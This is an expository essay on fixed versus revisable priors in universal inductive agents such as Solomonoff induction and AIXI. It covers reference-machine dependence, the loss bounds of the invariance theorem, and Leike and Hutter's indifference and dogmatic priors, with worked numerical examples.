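# Fixed versus revisable priors in universal inductive agents

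## What is a universal agent's prior, and what would it mean to revise it?

A universal inductive agent is an idealised learner whose hypotheses cover every pattern that a computer program could produce. Like any Bayesian, it gives each hypothesis a weight and shifts the weights as observations come in. Its prior is the set of weights it holds before the first observation. Ray Solomonoff described a purely predictive version in 1964, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that acts, called AIXI. Neither is computable, so no machine can run either exactly, but they are useful as theoretical limits. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places universal AI at the far end of a scale of machine intelligence and compares the theory to thermodynamics, which is not by itself a guide to building an engine.

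The prior is chosen before any evidence is available to guide the choice, so two designers could reasonably choose different priors. If the choice turns out badly, a designer may naturally want the agent to improve its prior. "Improve its prior" can mean at least four things, and telling them apart requires knowing what the prior assigns weights to.

### Hypotheses as programs

In this theory, a hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation after any history of observations. For a fair coin, the rule gives heads a probability of one half whatever came before. For an ordered deck of cards, the cards already turned over determine the next one, so the rule gives that card a probability of 1. Both examples come from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which doesn't distinguish between hypotheses, models and environments, since all of them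 are probability distributions over what the agent will observe.

A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, has an endless tape, a head that reads and writes symbols on it, and a finite table of rules. For every computable task, there is a Turing machine that does it. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine by reading a description of it, much as one laptop can run any program. To measure hypotheses, a theorist picks one universal machine, called the reference machine and written here as U.

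With U in place, simplicity becomes a number. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A row of one thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A random thousand-digit number has high complexity because a program that prints it can't be much shorter than the number itself. A string's complexity also depends on the reference machine. For any string, however irregular, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1, so the choice of machine is partly arbitrary.

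Hypotheses can involve chance, so the programs need a source of randomness. The theory uses monotone machines, which read bits from a one-way input tape and print on a one-way output tape that they cannot revise. When the input bits are coin flips, such a machine prints each possible string with some probability, as a hypothesis requires. Some machines stop printing after a few symbols and loop forever, so the probabilities of the possible continuations may add up to less than one. A probability assignment that allows this is called a semimeasure. The hypothesis class contains all semimeasures that are lower-semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate their values ever more closely from below, without needing a bound on the remaining error. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an extension of Hutter's framework, restates the standard result that monotone machines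 with random input generate exactly this class, which is the sense in which the hypotheses are programs.

It remains to assign the weights. The usual choice gives each hypothesis ν the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes ten bits more to specify starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The definition in Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, is broader: any assignment is a universal prior if it gives positive weight to every member of the class and the weights sum to at most one. Averaging the hypotheses with these weights yields a single predictor, the universal mixture:

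ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

A second way to construct a universal mixture, which some people find more persuasive, is to feed the reference machine random bits and assign each string x the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program of length n turns up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs dominate without anyone explicitly adding a preference for them. The two constructions produce the same class of mixtures, but they may assign different probabilities for a given machine.

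### Prediction and action

Solomonoff prediction is conditioning on the universal mixture. After the string x, the probability that the next symbol is a is

ξ(a | x) = ξ(xa) / ξ(x)

Computing this ratio implicitly gives each hypothesis a new weight, w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x). Hypotheses that assigned a high probability to what happened gain weight, those that assigned it a low probability lose weight, and any that ruled it out drop to zero and stay there. The prediction is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts under the new weights. The calculation uses only the observations and the original prior.

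AIXI adds choice. Time runs in cycles: the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now an environment, a rule that gives the probability of the next percept from the whole history of actions and percepts. An environment may respond to what the agent has done but cannot depend on what it will do later. A policy is a rule that takes each history to an action. With a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less, the value of a policy at the start is

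V = (1 − γ) · E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

where E is the expectation when that policy meets a given environment, and the factor in front keeps the value between 0 and 1. AIXI is the policy with the highest value when the environment is the universal mixture itself. It plans over the whole future, and the plan takes account of what it expects to learn, so an action with a poor immediate reward can still be the best one if it is likely to reveal something useful.

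*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as the Bayes-optimal agent with respect to its prior. This means that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment. The prior therefore supplies both the agent's beliefs and the standard by which it counts as optimal. AIXI's beliefs also influence its actions, and therefore what it observes, whereas a pure predictor sees the same sequence whatever it believes.

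### Conditioning compared with a change of prior

An example from Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, is small enough to work by hand. A food inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. Suppose that she starts with 90% of her weight on the careful kitchen and 10% on the careless one. (In a universal prior, odds of nine to one would mean that the careless-kitchen program is a little over three bits longer.)

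She tests one dish and it is infected. Under her two hypotheses, the prior probability of this was 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. The careless kitchen accounts for 0.020 of that, so its new weight is 0.020 / 0.029, or 69%, and her forecast that the next dish will be infected rises from 2.9% to about 14%. Infection is twenty times as likely if the kitchen is careless, so the odds on carelessness go from 1:9 to 20:9.

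Now suppose she hasn't tested any dishes, but decides that she was too trusting and that 50:50 would be a more sensible place to start. The odds on carelessness increase ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, without any new evidence.

| Weight on the careless kitchen | Prior of 90:10 | Prior of 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10% | 50% |
| After one infected dish | 69% | 95% |
| After one clean dish | 8% | 45% |

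When the inspector conditions on a test result, she stays in the same column. The 90:10 prior determined the figures of 69% and 8% before she ordered anything, and the test only settled which one applied. Changing the prior moves her to the other column, where the answer for every dish she could test differs from the one in the first column. The factor of nine also stays in the odds however many more dishes she tests, even when it no longer visibly changes the percentages.

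### Four things that "improving the prior" can mean

**Conditioning** changes what the agent believes but leaves its original prior unchanged, so it revises the prior only in a loose sense. Statisticians often call today's weights the prior for tomorrow's data, and the update rule in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* fits this usage. The rule multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to the latest percept, then divides by the probability the mixture gave to it. The result is the starting weight for the next step, so in this sense AIXI gets a new prior every cycle. But multiplying the steps together gives the original weight times the probability of the whole history under that hypothesis, divided by the mixture's probability for the same history. The original prior is therefore still a factor in every later credence.

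**Learning under a hyperprior** is conditioning one level up, though it looks more like revision. A hyperprior is a prior over priors, so data can shift weight from one prior to another. Suppose the inspector gives equal weight to the 90:10 and 50:50 priors. An infected dish had a probability of 2.9% under the 90:10 prior and 10.5% under the 50:50 prior, so one such dish raises the share of the 50:50 prior from 50% to 78%. Her credences about the kitchen are still exactly what they would be if she had started with the average of the two priors, 70:30, and conditioned on the dish. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves the corresponding result for universal agents, that a universal mixture of universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture.

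**Widening the prior** means adding hypotheses that were not in it, usually because someone has thought of a new possibility, which is called awareness growth. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's story, the inspector orders five dishes and all five test positive. Given only her two hypotheses, the odds that the kitchen is careless are now above 350,000 to one. But even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes out of five only about once in 3,000 visits, and it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test comes out positive. Bayes' rule cannot add this hypothesis, because it only redistributes weight among hypotheses that already have some. A missing hypothesis has in effect a weight of zero, and it stays at zero because Bayes' rule updates weights by multiplying them.

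Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore supplement Bayes' rule with a second rule. Their inspector starts with a catch-all hypothesis, whose only content is that none of the explicit hypotheses is right. When a new hypothesis is added, it takes its weight from the catch-all, which shrinks, and the ratios among the old hypotheses' weights stay the same. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes the same invariance using the statistician Dennis Lindley's phrase "extending the conversation". Preserving the old ratios does not determine how much weight the new hypothesis should get, and this can matter a great deal. If we ignore the catch-all and give the contaminated-strips hypothesis an initial weight of 1%, the five positive tests raise it to 99.7%. If its initial weight is one in a million, they raise it to only 3%, and nearly all the rest stays with the careless-kitchen hypothesis.

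A universal prior seems to escape the difficulty. It gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight from the outset, whether or not anybody has thought of it, so contaminated strips would already have been included. The question of widening the class still arises for practical approximations, which can carry only a limited number of hypotheses. It also arises for the ideal agent, because its class excludes some environments. AIXI is not itself lower-semicomputable, so an environment that contains another AIXI is outside its class.

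**Replacing the weights** means changing them for some reason other than an observation while keeping the same list of hypotheses, as the inspector did in moving from 90:10 to 50:50. Universality barely restricts such changes. Leike and Hutter show that if ξ is a universal mixture with lower-semicomputable weights and ρ is any environment in the class, then qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture for any rational q > 0 and q′ ≥ 0 with q + q′ ≤ 1. If q and q′ are both one half, the new prior is still universal, even though ρ, however complicated, now holds at least half of the total weight and every other hypothesis keeps half of what it had.

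It matters who replaces the prior. A designer outside the agent may know things that the agent does not. The options that Genewein and colleagues mention include restricting the hypothesis class, which would introduce strong assumptions, and measuring complexity with a different universal machine, so that different environments count as simple. An agent that reconsiders its own weights after reflection is in a more awkward position, because it has to judge the proposed change using credences that came from the prior under review.

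People can also revise a prior to avoid changing their minds. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) describes people whose stated confidence does not move as relevant information comes in, and attributes this to their changing their priors afterward to cancel out the evidence. An inspector could stay at 10% after an infected dish by claiming that she had really started at about half a percent. The paper's proposed remedy is to state priors in advance. That is good advice for anyone who might be tempted to protect an opinion, but replacing a prior is not always cheating. The inspector who moved to 50:50 did so before testing anything, so she had no result to explain away.

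The term "prior revision" properly applies only to widening and replacement, because only they change the prior itself. Widening adds hypotheses and can leave the ratios among the old hypotheses' weights intact, while replacement can reverse those ratios without adding any hypotheses. An agent can condition flawlessly forever without revising its prior. Learning under a hyperprior can change forecasts as sharply as replacement would, but anyone who knew the hyperprior could have worked out in advance how the agent would respond to each possible history. Much disagreement about whether universal agents can repair a bad prior comes from people having different operations in mind. Someone who says that agents can repair one may be thinking of conditioning, perhaps with a hyperprior, while someone who says that they cannot may accept the same calculation and mean only that the initial weights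 never change.

A designer who builds an agent on this model must either choose a prior once and rely on conditioning alone from then on, or give the agent a way to change the prior later. Under which option would a bad initial prior do less lasting harm?

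## Does the choice of reference machine stop mattering as evidence comes in?

When a universal mixture is used only to predict a sequence, not to choose actions, changing its reference machine changes its total loss by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the sequence. The short proof puts no limit on how large that number can be, and this causes most of the disagreement about reference machines.

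### The dominance inequality

Take two universal mixtures, ξ and ξ′, built on different machines. If the weights in ξ′ are lower-semicomputable, as the usual weights 2^(−K(ν)) are, then ξ′ is itself a lower-semicomputable semimeasure. It therefore appears somewhere in the sum that defines ξ, with some positive weight c. No term in that sum is negative, so dropping all the others can only make the total smaller:

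ξ(x) ≥ c · ξ′(x) for every string x

Mathematicians call this dominance. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states it as M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(x) for every hypothesis ρ in the class, where M is the mixture produced by feeding random bits to the reference machine. If 40 bits are enough to describe a second machine's mixture to the first machine, the first mixture gives every string at least 2^(−40) times the probability that the second does. Swapping the two mixtures gives another constant, which may be very different.

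The constant has a simple source. To run a Python program on a machine that only understands C, one first supplies a Python interpreter written in C. In general, if K_U(V) is the length of the shortest string that makes machine U behave like machine V, then

K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + K_U(V) for every string s

because U can read that string, turn into V, and then run V's shortest program for s. This is the invariance theorem: changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on s. People in the field call the translating string a compiler.

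Dominance turns into a statement about forecasts through log loss. A forecaster who gave probability p to what happened loses −log₂ p bits, so a forecast of one half costs 1 bit, a forecast of one quarter costs 2, and certainty costs nothing. The probability of a whole string is the product of the successive forecasts, which means that the losses add up to −log₂ ξ(x) if the mixture gives the empty string a probability of 1. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

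total loss of ξ ≤ total loss of ξ′ + log₂(1/c)

The last term is a constant that doesn't depend on the data or how much of it there is. If the constant is 40 bits, the average extra loss is at most 0.04 bits per observation after a thousand observations, and this bound keeps falling as more arrive.

If a deterministic rule that takes K bits to specify generates a binary sequence, the mixture's total loss is at most K bits. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the true next symbol a probability of one half or less, so it can make that mistake at most K times, a bound that Leike and Hutter also cite. If a computable random process μ generates the data instead, the mixture's expected extra loss compared with a forecaster who knows μ is never negative at any step, and the sum over all steps is at most K(μ). Because this sum is finite, the expected extra loss per step must shrink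 to zero, and the mixture's forecasts approach those of μ with probability 1. A mixture built on another machine also approaches μ, so the two mixtures end up agreeing. There are sequences on which they do not, but the probability that μ produces any of them is zero.

Choosing a machine is no more disciplined than choosing weights by hand, because the two constructions are equivalent. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove this by building, for any lower-semicomputable weights, however contrived, a universal machine whose random-bits prior matches the resulting mixture on every non-empty string. They split each weight into powers of two, give each piece a codeword of matching length, and have the machine imitate the corresponding hypothesis whenever it reads one of the codewords.

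Wood and colleagues also find that dominance is a weaker property than being a universal mixture. Every universal mixture leaves some probability that the sequence stops. Altering a dominant semimeasure so that the first bit is certain to arrive removes this probability at the first step but preserves dominance, so the result dominates every hypothesis without being a universal mixture. The convergence proof requires only dominance. They leave open whether universal mixtures have any advantage in prediction.

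### A worked example

In a simple example, there are only two hypotheses about a binary sequence: a fair coin produces it, or every symbol is a 1. If the "always 1" program is 10 bits longer than the fair-coin program on one machine, its prior odds are 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand. On another machine it might be 30 bits longer, with prior odds of about one in a billion. Each observed 1 doubles the odds on either machine, because it has probability 1 under "always 1" and one half under the coin.

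| 1s observed so far | Weight on "always 1" (starting odds 2^(−10)) | Forecast of another 1 | Weight on "always 1" (starting odds 2^(−30)) | Forecast of another 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | under 0.0001% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% | about 0.0001% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 50% | 75% |

The first predictor reaches even odds after 10 observations and the second after 30. If the 1s continue forever, the predictors' total losses approach 10 and 30 bits. Most of the 20-bit difference builds up between the tenth observation and the thirtieth, while the second predictor still gives each 1 a probability of about one half and so loses about a bit each time. If the coin is fair, the choice of machine hardly matters, because the first 0 eliminates "always 1" under both priors and the two forecasts are identical from then on.

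The number of observations needed depends on how sharply the hypotheses disagree. If we replace "always 1" with a coin that lands on 1 in 60% of tosses, each toss of that coin supplies on average only 0.029 bits of evidence against fairness. Making up 10 bits then takes about 340 tosses, and making up 30 bits takes about 1,030.

More realistically, the bias is unknown and the predictor has to learn it. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, extend the loss bound to families of hypotheses with unknown parameters. They build a single machine that draws a parameter at random, with finer precision as the data grow, and generates data from it. The universal machine can imitate this machine, so dominance applies. For a well-behaved family with one unknown parameter, the universal predictor's loss exceeds that of the best-fitting parameter by at most about half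 of log₂ n bits, plus a constant that depends on neither the data nor n. The first term comes from learning the parameter, and the constant comes from describing the family to the reference machine. The constant can remain the larger term even with a lot of data. After a million tosses, half of log₂ n is only about 10 bits, so a 30-bit constant is still three times as large.

### How bad a machine can be

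The theorems put no limit on how large the constant can be. For example, a machine could read a thousand bits of input and check whether they are all zeros. If they are, it hands the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine. If they aren't, it copies the rest of the input straight to its output. Given random bits, this machine produces fair coin flips except with probability 2^(−1000), yet it is universal because it can run any program that is preceded by a thousand zeros. A predictor that uses it needs about 1,010 consecutive 1s to reach the even odds that the first predictor above reached in 10. Requiring a million zeros instead would delay it for a million observations. However many observations a designer expects to collect, there is a universal machine whose predictor will have learned almost nothing by then. Leike and Hutter make the matching point about errors, which is that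 if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the bound allows a mistake at every one of the first m steps.

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an example of the opposite fault. An ordinary machine gives a string s of a million coin flips a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000). A bad machine could print s if its first input bit is 0, and pass the rest of its input to the ordinary machine if the first bit is 1. The bad machine is universal and gives s a probability of over one half.

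For a pure predictor, Müller's bad machine is much less harmful than it looks. It can imitate the ordinary machine using one extra bit, so its total loss on any data is at most one bit more than the ordinary machine's. A prior hurts a predictor by giving the truth very little weight. If the prior favours an absurd hypothesis that makes definite predictions, the data quickly refute it. The password machine does more damage because it favours the fair coin, which is compatible with any data, and each binary observation provides at most one bit of evidence against it.

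The bound also doesn't limit when the losses occur. Suppose one rule is "always 1" and another is "1 for the first million symbols, then 0 forever". This is a version of Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the predicate "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green if observed by now and blue otherwise. On a natural-looking machine the switching rule takes a longer program than "always 1", but on some universal machines it takes a shorter one. Both rules predict the same first million symbols, so the odds between them stay where the prior put them. If those odds are a thousand to one in favour of switching, then after a million 1s the predictor will be almost certain that the next symbol is 0. When another 1 appears, it loses about 10 bits at once. The total loss is within the bound, but the predictor's long record of success gave no indication that this loss was coming.

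### The search for a natural machine

All this would matter less if mathematics could identify a privileged machine. Müller's attempt started from the observation that strange machines are hard to imitate. His bad machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one. He therefore imagined a random walk among universal computers. After a universal computer reads one random bit, it treats the rest of its input as some computer, perhaps a different one, would. Each further bit is another step of the walk, which is restricted to universal computers. If the long-run share of time at each computer settled to a stationary distribution, the easily imitated computers would get the larger shares. Averaging the priors of all the computers, weighted by these shares, would then give a prior that depended on no particular machine.

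Müller proved that no such distribution exists. He constructed an infinite sequence of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where Mᵢ reads the next i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal computer, and otherwise it turns into the next computer in the sequence. The chance of leaving the sequence at stage i is 2^(−i), so a walk that starts at M₁ has a chance of ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.29, of moving along the sequence forever. The shares therefore never settle.

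A smaller set of computers can have a stationary distribution. Müller gives an example, an infinite family in which a certain word in the input resets every member to one chosen universal computer, but someone has to choose the word and the computer. He also shows that for any family that has a stationary distribution, relabelling all of its outputs by a computable permutation gives a family that works equally well. Some permutations give a different family, so no family is the natural one.

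Müller interprets the relabelling as a change in how strings describe things. The state of a box of gas can be written with positions before velocities or the other way round, and nothing about the gas favours either order. He concludes that every attempt to remove machine-dependence must fail because of the same ambiguity. This goes further than his theorems, which concern one construction. The argument is persuasive against any criterion that treats all encodings alike, but less so against a designer who has a reason from outside the mathematics to prefer one encoding, such as knowledge of how the sensors encode their readings.

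Averaging over machines with hand-picked weights doesn't help either. Young's result on mixtures of mixtures implies that each such average is another universal mixture, and Wood and colleagues' result implies that it is the prior of a single machine.

Another proposal, which Leike and Hutter trace to Hutter's 2005 book, is to accept a machine only if it has a short compiler on the reference machine. This would exclude Müller's bad machine, which takes a million bits to describe, but it would let in the password machine, since "a thousand zeros" is easy to describe. Leike and Hutter therefore also consider requiring the reference machine to have a short compiler on the new one, a test the password machine fails. They point out that both tests measure distance from a machine somebody has already chosen. If Müller's bad machine were the reference, it would pass and the ordinary machine would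 fail.

### Computable approximations need not converge

The arguments so far concern ideal predictors, but no universal mixture is computable. Defenders of universal induction usually reply that it can be approximated, for example by a search for short programs that stops after a fixed time. To the objection that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary, they reply with convergence. Each reply has some force alone, but defenders can't rely on both together, because the approximations need not converge.

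In the worked example, truncation can make the 20-bit disagreement permanent. If each predictor keeps only programs at most 25 bits longer than the fair-coin program, the first keeps "always 1" but the second drops it, and conditioning cannot bring it back. After a million 1s, the first predictor is practically certain that the next symbol will be 1, while the second still assigns it a probability of 50%.

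Extending the search as data arrive would fix the "always 1" case, but Hilary Putnam's 1963 diagonal argument shows that no repair of this type covers every case. Let p be any computable predictor whose probabilities for the next symbol add up to one, including one that extends its search by a computable schedule. Start a sequence with 0, and at each later step run p and write down whichever symbol it considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. After the first symbol, p never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above one half, so its probability for the first n symbols is at most 2^(−(n−1)), which goes to zero. But the sequence is computable, since a program can generate it by running p and following this rule. A universal mixture would therefore give it positive weight and make a limited number of mistakes on it. The same argument doesn't work against the universal mixture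 itself, because no program can compute the mixture's predictions.

Every computable predictor thus fails on some sequence, and different predictors can fail on different sequences. If p gives positive probability to the sequence that defeats p′, then on that sequence p becomes nearly certain of each next symbol, while p′ never gives it more than one half. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the standard theorem on the merging of opinions in 1962. It requires that any event with positive probability under one prior also have positive probability under the other. Dominance guarantees this condition for universal mixtures, but computable approximations have no such guarantee. When the condition fails, one of the priors must give positive probability to evidence that would drive the two toward complete disagreement.

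A defender can reply that the agent's real prior is the universal mixture, and that the program only estimates its probabilities, just as a pocket calculator's ten digits only approximate pi. This works if an agent can have a prior that it cannot compute. But it is hard to see what would give a physical system such a prior, since a computable procedure produces all its forecasts and decisions. The comparison with pi is also too favorable, because a calculator's error has a known bound, while there is no general way to tell how far off a time-limited search for short programs is.

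Someone could instead admit only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero. The admitted predictors would then converge, but they would all exclude some computable sequences before seeing any data, and a universal prior was originally attractive because it covered every computable pattern. Subjective Bayesians can most easily accept that agreement depends on shared assumptions, because they already hold that a prior expresses substantive assumptions. Their position gives up the claim that universality makes the choice of prior objective.

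Approximations still have some value despite the dilemma. If an approximation is a weighted average over a list of hypotheses, the dominance argument applies to each hypothesis on the list, with a constant equal to the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's weight. Two designers whose lists both include the true process can therefore still expect their predictors to agree eventually, but the universality of the ideal does not guarantee that their lists include it.

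### What revision could be worth to a predictor

By the loss bound, replacing one universal prior with another can save an ideal predictor at most log₂(1/c) bits over its lifetime, where c is the weight that the old mixture gave to the new one. A designer can fix the prior and never revise it if the predictor will make millions of forecasts, no single error matters much, and the constant is a few hundred bits. But if the predictor will make only fifty forecasts, or if one forecast matters more than all the rest, those few hundred bits may exceed everything it could lose, which makes the bound useless. The designer has to judge in advance, without a theorem to rely on, whether the reference machine gives short programs to the regularities that the data are likely to contain. For a computable predictor, the designer also has to check that its list contains those regularities at all.

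These guarantees hold only when the data come from a process in the hypothesis class and the predictor does not influence the data. Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem holds for AIXI, whose actions influence what it observes.

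## How can a bad prior trap an agent that acts?

A predictor receives the same data whatever it believes, so any hypothesis that makes definite claims about the data is eventually tested. An agent's actions, however, partly determine what it observes. If a hypothesis predicts that an action will lead to ruin, and the agent avoids the action for that reason, the agent will never observe evidence against the hypothesis. Leike and Hutter constructed universal priors that exploit this problem, and under some of them AIXI can follow a bad policy forever.

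Their main tool is the earlier lemma that a universal mixture ξ blended with any permitted environment ρ is still a universal mixture. A predictor loses little from a half-and-half blend, just as it loses little from Müller's bad machine, but an agent can lose far more, depending on how ρ responds to its actions.

### A prior that makes all actions equal

The indifference prior, the simpler of the two constructions, works on an agent that lives for m cycles. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter's machine reads the first m bits of its program as a mask, flips the agent's action in each cycle where the mask has a 1, and runs the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine with the altered actions.

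When random bits fill the mask, each action reaches the simulated environment as a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, whichever one the agent chose. Even if 1 is certain to earn a reward and 0 is certain not to under the ordinary mixture, each has a 50% chance of earning one under the new mixture. Experience doesn't help, because the agent can infer a cycle's mask bit from its outcome but learns nothing about the next bit. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward over the agent's life, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

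Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural. It has no program of m bits or fewer, and it suits only one length of lifetime. If the agent lives longer and the machine stays the same, the theorem no longer applies.

### The dogmatic prior

The second construction makes AIXI follow a policy of someone else's choosing. Let π be any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever". Leike and Hutter define an environment ν in two parts:

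- As long as every action so far agrees with π, ν gives each percept exactly the probability that the ordinary mixture ξ gives it.
- From the first action that departs from π, ν returns a blank observation and a reward of 0 in every cycle, forever.

They call permanent zero reward hell. Because π is computable and ξ is lower-semicomputable, ν belongs to the hypothesis class, so the lemma allows the blend

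ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. The two weights add up to less than one, which the definition of a universal prior permits.

Consider what conditioning does to this prior while the agent obeys π. For any history h on that path, ν(h) = ξ(h), so Bayes' rule multiplies both parts of the blend by the same number. After h, the share of ν is

½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1 / (1 + ε)

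With ε = 0.01, the threat has 99.01% of the weight and the ordinary mixture has 0.99%. These weights are still the same after a billion actions.

Now compare the values of the two choices. The two parts of the blend agree about what obedience brings, so obeying is worth at least what ξ expects π to earn from here on. If the agent deviates, ν gives a value of 0, and ξ gives at most 1 because no reward exceeds 1. Weighting these by the two shares gives

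value of deviating ≤ ε / (1 + ε) < ε

Therefore, as long as the policy π has an expected value above ε under ξ, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one. For example, if ε = 0.01 and the highest possible value is 1, deviating is worth less than 0.01, so AIXI follows π as long as π's expected value under ξ is above 0.01.

Suppose an agent has two levers and a policy of always pulling the left one. The left lever gives a reward of 1 on 20% of pulls, and the right lever gives the same reward on 90%. Assume, generously, that the ordinary mixture estimates both rates correctly.

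| Choice | Value under the threat (99.01% of the weight) | Value under the ordinary mixture (0.99%) | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling left | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Switch to the right lever | 0 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The agent stays with the left lever. A single winning pull on the right lever would reduce ν's weight to zero, because ν assigns that percept zero probability, and the agent would then continue with the ordinary mixture. But the agent believes that pulling the right lever carries a 99% chance of losing everything, and given that belief it is right to refuse. The fault is in the prior, not in the calculation of expected reward. The odds of 100 to 1 stay as the designer set them until somebody changes the prior or the agent pulls the right lever. The agent gives up most of its reward to avoid a trap that exists in one of its hypotheses but not in the actual environment.

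AIXI may leave π if π's expected value falls below ε, because it then has little to lose. But the designer chooses ε, and can make it small enough to prevent this for as long as the rewards matter much. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first 459 cycles accounts for less than 1% of the total value. There are only finitely many histories that short, and after each of them π's expected value under ξ is still positive. If ε is below the smallest of these values, AIXI follows π throughout the 459 cycles, even if every reward is zero. Its value in any environment is then within 0.01 of π's. Leike and Hutter show that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one under some universal prior.

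### Accurate forecasts and poor decisions

In Leike and Hutter's most telling example, the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence in each cycle and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Its actions don't affect the sequence. Suppose the sequence is computable and π guesses every third bit correctly and the others wrongly. The average reward of π is 1/3, well above 0.01, so AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π also gets a third of the bits right, while guessing by coin toss would get about half right.

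This agent learns the sequence from its rewards, which show whether each guess was correct and therefore what each bit was. Eventually it expects, accurately, that its next guess will be wrong, but it makes that guess anyway because it gives the correct guess a 99% chance of leading to hell.

As a Bayesian agent follows a policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, a result called on-policy convergence. Hutter proved a version of it in 2005, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves convergence with probability 1 whenever the agent's hypothesis class contains the true environment. The proof uses the dominance inequality and the merging of opinions, as in pure prediction. The theorem covers only the policy the agent follows. If another policy is better but the agent rates it lower, the agent may never try it, and the theorem doesn't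 guarantee that the agent will correct the low rating.

Young reconciles AIXI's bad decisions with the guarantees for prediction by pointing out that the error bounds can be large. The dogmatic prior ξ′ is a harder case because its bound is small. It gives every sequence of percepts at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ does, so when ε = 0.01, its total log loss exceeds ξ's by less than 8 bits, whatever the agent does. On the obedient path, ξ′ and ξ make the same forecasts. A designer who judged ξ′ by its predictions would find nothing wrong with it, even though the agent could be losing most of the available reward in every cycle.

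### When the threat fails

AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward. In the example above, suppose the agent expects π's guess to be wrong in some cycle. Obeying is then worth about 0, while the other guess is worth about 0.0099, the 0.99% weight on the ordinary mixture times a reward of 1. The agent tries the other guess, receives a reward that was impossible under ν, and from then on acts on the ordinary mixture. Leike and Hutter remark that an agent this hedonistic has no reason to heed a threat about the future. However, this escape requires obedience to look almost worthless at some point, which never happens with the levers. The next pull on the left is worth 0.20 and the next pull on the right 0.009, so an agent with a one-step horizon stays on the left too.

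A broader exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current state and the action. The process is ergodic if the agent eventually returns to its starting state whatever it does, which excludes traps. In this class, a Bayesian agent's value converges to that of the best policy, provided that its effective horizon keeps growing. The effective horizon is the number of future cycles that carry all but a small fraction of the discounted value. Leike explains that growth matters because exploring the whole process to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of cycles, which becomes a vanishing share of a lengthening horizon.

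Many agents don't meet this condition. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, an agent of any age has a horizon of 459 cycles, beyond which lies less than 1% of the total value. Leike notes that if the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can lock in a Bayesian agent even in the ergodic class. An agent with this discount factor will avoid a 10,000-cycle punishment as if it were permanent, even though it ends and so isn't a trap, because everything after it contributes less than 10^(−43) of the total value.

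The exception also requires a prior that covers only ergodic processes. AIXI's class includes hell, so AIXI has no guarantee even if its actual environment is ergodic. A designer could remove environments with traps from the class, but the agent would then give no weight to traps that do exist and have no reason to be careful near them.

### Optimal by what standard?

Leike and Hutter examine the standards that made AIXI look optimal and find that one depends on the reference machine and another excludes no policy. These findings weaken a possible defense of AIXI, that it is still provably optimal with a sensible prior. Before these results, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) called the model "completely and essentially uniquely defined", in contrast to Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open.

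Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure a policy's intelligence by its value in every environment, weighted by a universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the value that π achieves in ν. The sum equals the value of π under the universal mixture, and AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises that value. So AIXI has the highest possible score if the same machine defines both the agent and the measure. The lowest score goes to its mirror image, a policy that minimises expected reward.

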